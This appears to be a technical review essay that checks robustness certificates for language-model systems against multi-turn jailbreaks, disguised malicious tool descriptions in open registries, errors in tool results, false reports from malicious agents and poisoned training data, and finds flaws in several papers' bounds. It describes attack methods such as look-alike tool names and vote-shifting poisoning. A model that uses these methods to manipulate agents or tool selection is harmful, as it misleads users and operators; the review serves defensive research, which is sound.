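The second improvement uses the safety margin, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has "(α, β)-safety persistence" if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. This implies ρₖ ≥ βᵏ. Liu and colleagues describe this bound as an improvement on pᵏ when β is larger than p, and give β = 0.98 and p = 0.9 as an example.

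By definition, β can never be larger than p. If a turn ends safely in only 90% of cases, it can't end both safely and with enough margin in 98%. The persistence bound is therefore never higher than the product bound. For Llama 2, however, the researchers report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78, which can only result from how they estimated the two numbers.

Their combined bound has a similar problem. It multiplies the mode bound for each route by β^τ, so it can't exceed the mode bound. Yet for Llama 2 over five turns, they report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for modes alone. The printed algorithm would not give 0.36 either. It assigns zero to every mode except the one the conversation starts in and then repeatedly takes minima, so with four separate modes the combined bound is always zero.

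### What the reported numbers measure

Liu and colleagues tested six language models with harmful requests from AdvBench. The last column shows how often the models stayed safe through ten turns of a Crescendo-style attack.

| Model | Product bound, 5 turns | MTCR, 5 turns | Product bound, 10 turns | MTCR, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
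| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 30% |

For Llama 2, the MTCR figure falls to 0.05 after 15 turns and 0.02 after 20. The decay is still geometric, but each turn multiplies the figure by about 0.82 instead of 0.78.

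None of these figures, including those for the product bound, is a proven lower bound. The theory requires the worst case over all states and all permitted messages, but the researchers measured the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts per mode. Suppose one permitted edit in 1,000 always produces a harmful reply. The worst-case probability of a safe reply is then zero, but 100 random edits miss the harmful one about 90% of the time. A confidence interval doesn't help, because it describes the average over random edits.

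Even if the average were the right quantity, 100 samples would be too few for long conversations. If all 100 replies are safe, the 95% lower confidence bound is 0.970, which gives at most 0.55 over 20 turns. The maximum estimate of β is lower still, because the researchers set α so that about 5% of the safe samples fail the margin requirement. A model that never gives an unsafe reply therefore scores about 0.95, or about 0.90 after the confidence correction, which gives about 0.12 over 20 turns.

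The modes come from 500 safe conversations, which may not resemble the states an attacker can reach. The theorem also requires the modes to cover every safe state, but the researchers drew each boundary to include only 90% of the conversations in its group.

The permitted attacks are narrow as well. At each turn, the attacker may make up to five character edits to a reference message. The paper lists deleting the word "detailed" and the space after it as a permitted example, but this takes nine edits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a Crescendo attack, which consists of entirely different messages. A stronger attack could still push a model below its supposed bound, although they take the higher measured safety in the last column as confirmation that the bounds hold.

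### Sampled attacks on tool choice

An agent connected to hundreds of tools usually can't read all their descriptions, so a search program selects a short list and the language model picks a tool from it. In an open registry, anyone can publish a tool with a misleading description, so an attacker can influence the choice without changing the model or the user's request.

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, simulate such an attacker with a second language model. Each trial runs as follows:

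1. The program draws a user request and a pool of 300 genuine tools.
2. The attacking model writes descriptions for five new tools. Software then disguises them, for example by copying the input format of a genuine tool, using look-alike letters or adding "v2" or "[official]".
3. The search program lists ten tools, and the agent chooses one.
4. The attacking model sees the choice and replaces its five tools. The exchange lasts ten rounds.

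A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. The researchers run 1,000 independent trials and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability of success.

Let a be the agent's success rate against this simulated attacker and w its success rate against the strongest attacker who can publish five tools per round. The strongest attacker does at least as much damage, so w ≤ a. An upper confidence bound on a therefore also holds for w, but a lower bound may not, because a better attacker might reduce the success rate below it.

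Earlier versions of the work reported the lower bound on accuracy. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, an abstract for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls the method CATS and presents this bound as a measure of worst-case performance. In the current version, Yeon and colleagues rename the method LLMCert-T and report upper bounds. They explain that a low upper bound rules out a high success rate, whatever the agent achieves on an unaltered set of tools. LLMCert-T can therefore reliably show that an agent is fragile, but not that it is robust.

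With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent's model, the upper bound was about 0.20 both when the inserted tools looked more authoritative than the genuine ones and when near-duplicates crowded the list. The near-duplicates pushed the reference tool off the list within ten rounds in 89% of trials. When the researchers forced the search program to include a suitable tool, the bound stayed below 0.50, so the model often chose badly even when a suitable tool was on the list. None of the five defences they tested closed the gap under these two attacks.

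Requiring success in ten consecutive rounds is a demanding test. If each round had the same independent chance of success, a 20% success rate over ten rounds would mean 85% per round. The requirement makes sense when a single wrong call can expose data, but it exaggerates the problem if the agent can notice a mistake and try again. Yeon and colleagues also report a variant that permits recovery.

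Randomized ablation can't supply the missing lower bound when only one tool fits the request, because an inserted tool would be visible as often as the correct one. It can't certify a payment whose amount appears in a single e-mail for the same reason.

### Two errors in one tool result

An agent can choose the right tool and still get an inaccurate result. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies decisions about whether an agent may carry out a proposed action after a tool returns a structured record. The record contains labels, such as the source of the data, and numbers, such as a risk score. The method allows the action only if it would be permitted for every plausible version of the true record.

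In their example, a record from a credit check gives a risk score of 0.46, and the agent proposes to approve a transaction. The rules allow approval up to 0.60 for credit checks but only up to 0.52 for sanctions screening. Suppose the source label may be wrong and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is acceptable for a credit check. If only the label is wrong, the score is still 0.46, which is acceptable for sanctions screening. If both are wrong, the score may be 0.56 where the limit is 0.52, and the agent should not approve. Separate certificates for the two errors would therefore both pass, even though the decision is not safe when both errors occur together.

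CAGE solves this by listing every possible combination of labels and checking the full range of numbers for each. There were between 8 and 18 combinations when one label could be wrong. If the rules exist as a program, this needs no sampling or assumptions about a neural network. The check takes no free text as input, so a planted instruction can change what the agent proposes but not whether the check allows a given proposal.

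The guarantee covers one action and depends on the chosen tolerances. Delattre and colleagues set the tolerance for numbers at the 95th percentile of the errors in their tests, so about one such error in 20 exceeds it. If an agent relied on ten records with independent errors of this kind, the chance that at least one error exceeded the tolerance would be about 40%. The guarantee also does not cover completely fabricated records.

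### Agents that rely on each other's reports

In a system of several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that try to agree on a number. Each agent holds a value between 0 and 1, reads its neighbours' values and asks a language model to update its own. Malicious agents report false values. To defend against them, an agent adds Gaussian noise to the values it has received, queries the model repeatedly, discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest. It also queries its neighbours repeatedly to check that their reports are consistent.

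The main theorem divides the possible answers into regions and applies the Gaussian formula for image classifiers. If the false reports change an agent's input by less than the certified radius, the most likely region stays the same. But the agent acts on the average of the model's answers, which may lie outside that region. Suppose the model answers 0.2 in 60% of the queries and 0.9 in the other 40%. The most likely region is the one around 0.2, but the average is 0.48. The theorem would cover the agent's decision if the agent took a vote between regions instead.

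The researchers then argue that false information fades as it passes through the network. They estimate that an agent with certified radius r multiplies the size of a disturbance by 1 − Φ(r/σ). This formula is an approximation without a proof. At a radius of zero the factor is one half, which would mean that even an agent with no certificate halves the disturbance. Repeated queries don't solve the problem, since a malicious agent can give the same false value each time.

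The simulations are more encouraging. In a ring of ten agents, all using GPT-3.5 Turbo, malicious agents moved the normal agents' final values by an average of 0.125 without the defence and 0.013 with it. A simulation of ten drones holding a formation gave similar results. These results measure resistance to the simulated misinformation, whereas the theorem, applied to a vote, would guarantee one decision by one agent.

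### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also add harmful examples to the model's training data before any conversation begins. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, defend against this by dividing the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. The models vote on every token of an answer. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote, as with the feature sets of Hammoudeh and Lowd.

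They distinguish between stability, where no token changes, and validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Breaking validity can take more poisoned examples than breaking stability. Suppose 20 models give 9 votes to one token, 7 to a second and 4 to a third. Two poisoned examples can put the second token ahead. To make a harmful token with no votes win, the attacker needs six poisoned examples, which move four votes from the first token and two from the second. The harmful token then has 6 votes, against 5, 5 and 4 for the others.

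Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small models to choose tool calls, using 100 examples for each model. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to replace the chosen call with another valid one. The system chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, and an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor.

With this kind of guarantee, the radius for a sequence is the smallest radius of any of its tokens, so three tokens with radii of 12, 9 and 15 give a sequence radius of 9. The guarantee doesn't shrink by multiplication, because the attacker fixes the poisoned data in advance and the same data must change every answer. Long answers still tend to include a token with a small radius. With 20 models trained on human preferences, the basic certificate for one of the three tested model types covered an average of 6.1 tokens against one poisoned example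 and 0.5 tokens against nine.

Ghitu and Wicker's "multi-turn" certificate covers several prompts together. A user who doubts a harmful answer may ask "Are you sure?", so the certificate counts an attack as successful only if it controls every reply. Different prompts may require the attacker to corrupt different models, so a limited attack budget may not be enough for all of them. An optimisation program calculates the largest share of prompts that the attacker can change, and the remaining share is safe.

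Two parts of the printed version appear to be reversed. The theorem guarantees the share of prompts that the attacker can change, instead of the share the attacker can't change. The constraints let the attacker corrupt only models that already vote for the harmful token. These may be misprints, but the reported results are also too high.

For Gemma2-2B with 20 models and nine poisoned examples, 26.2% of prompts had an individual certificate for the first token, compared with 95.5% under the collective method. If the individual radii are exact, as the researchers say they are in the worst case, an attacker could change the first token for each of the other 73.8% by corrupting some set of nine models. In the hardest case, 17 models vote for the leading token and none for the harmful one, so all nine corrupted models must be among those 17. This is true of 14.5% of all sets of nine. A random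 set would therefore change at least 10.7% of the prompts on average, and the attacker's best set would change at least as many. The collective guarantee could then be no higher than 89.3%, below the reported 95.5%. The same calculation rules out the figures for the other two model types, unless the individual and collective tests used very different prompts.

Even a corrected certificate would apply only to a fixed list of prompts. In a real conversation, each prompt includes the earlier replies, so one changed reply alters every prompt after it. The definition of success is also too loose for an agent that makes payments, because an attacker may need to change only one payment.
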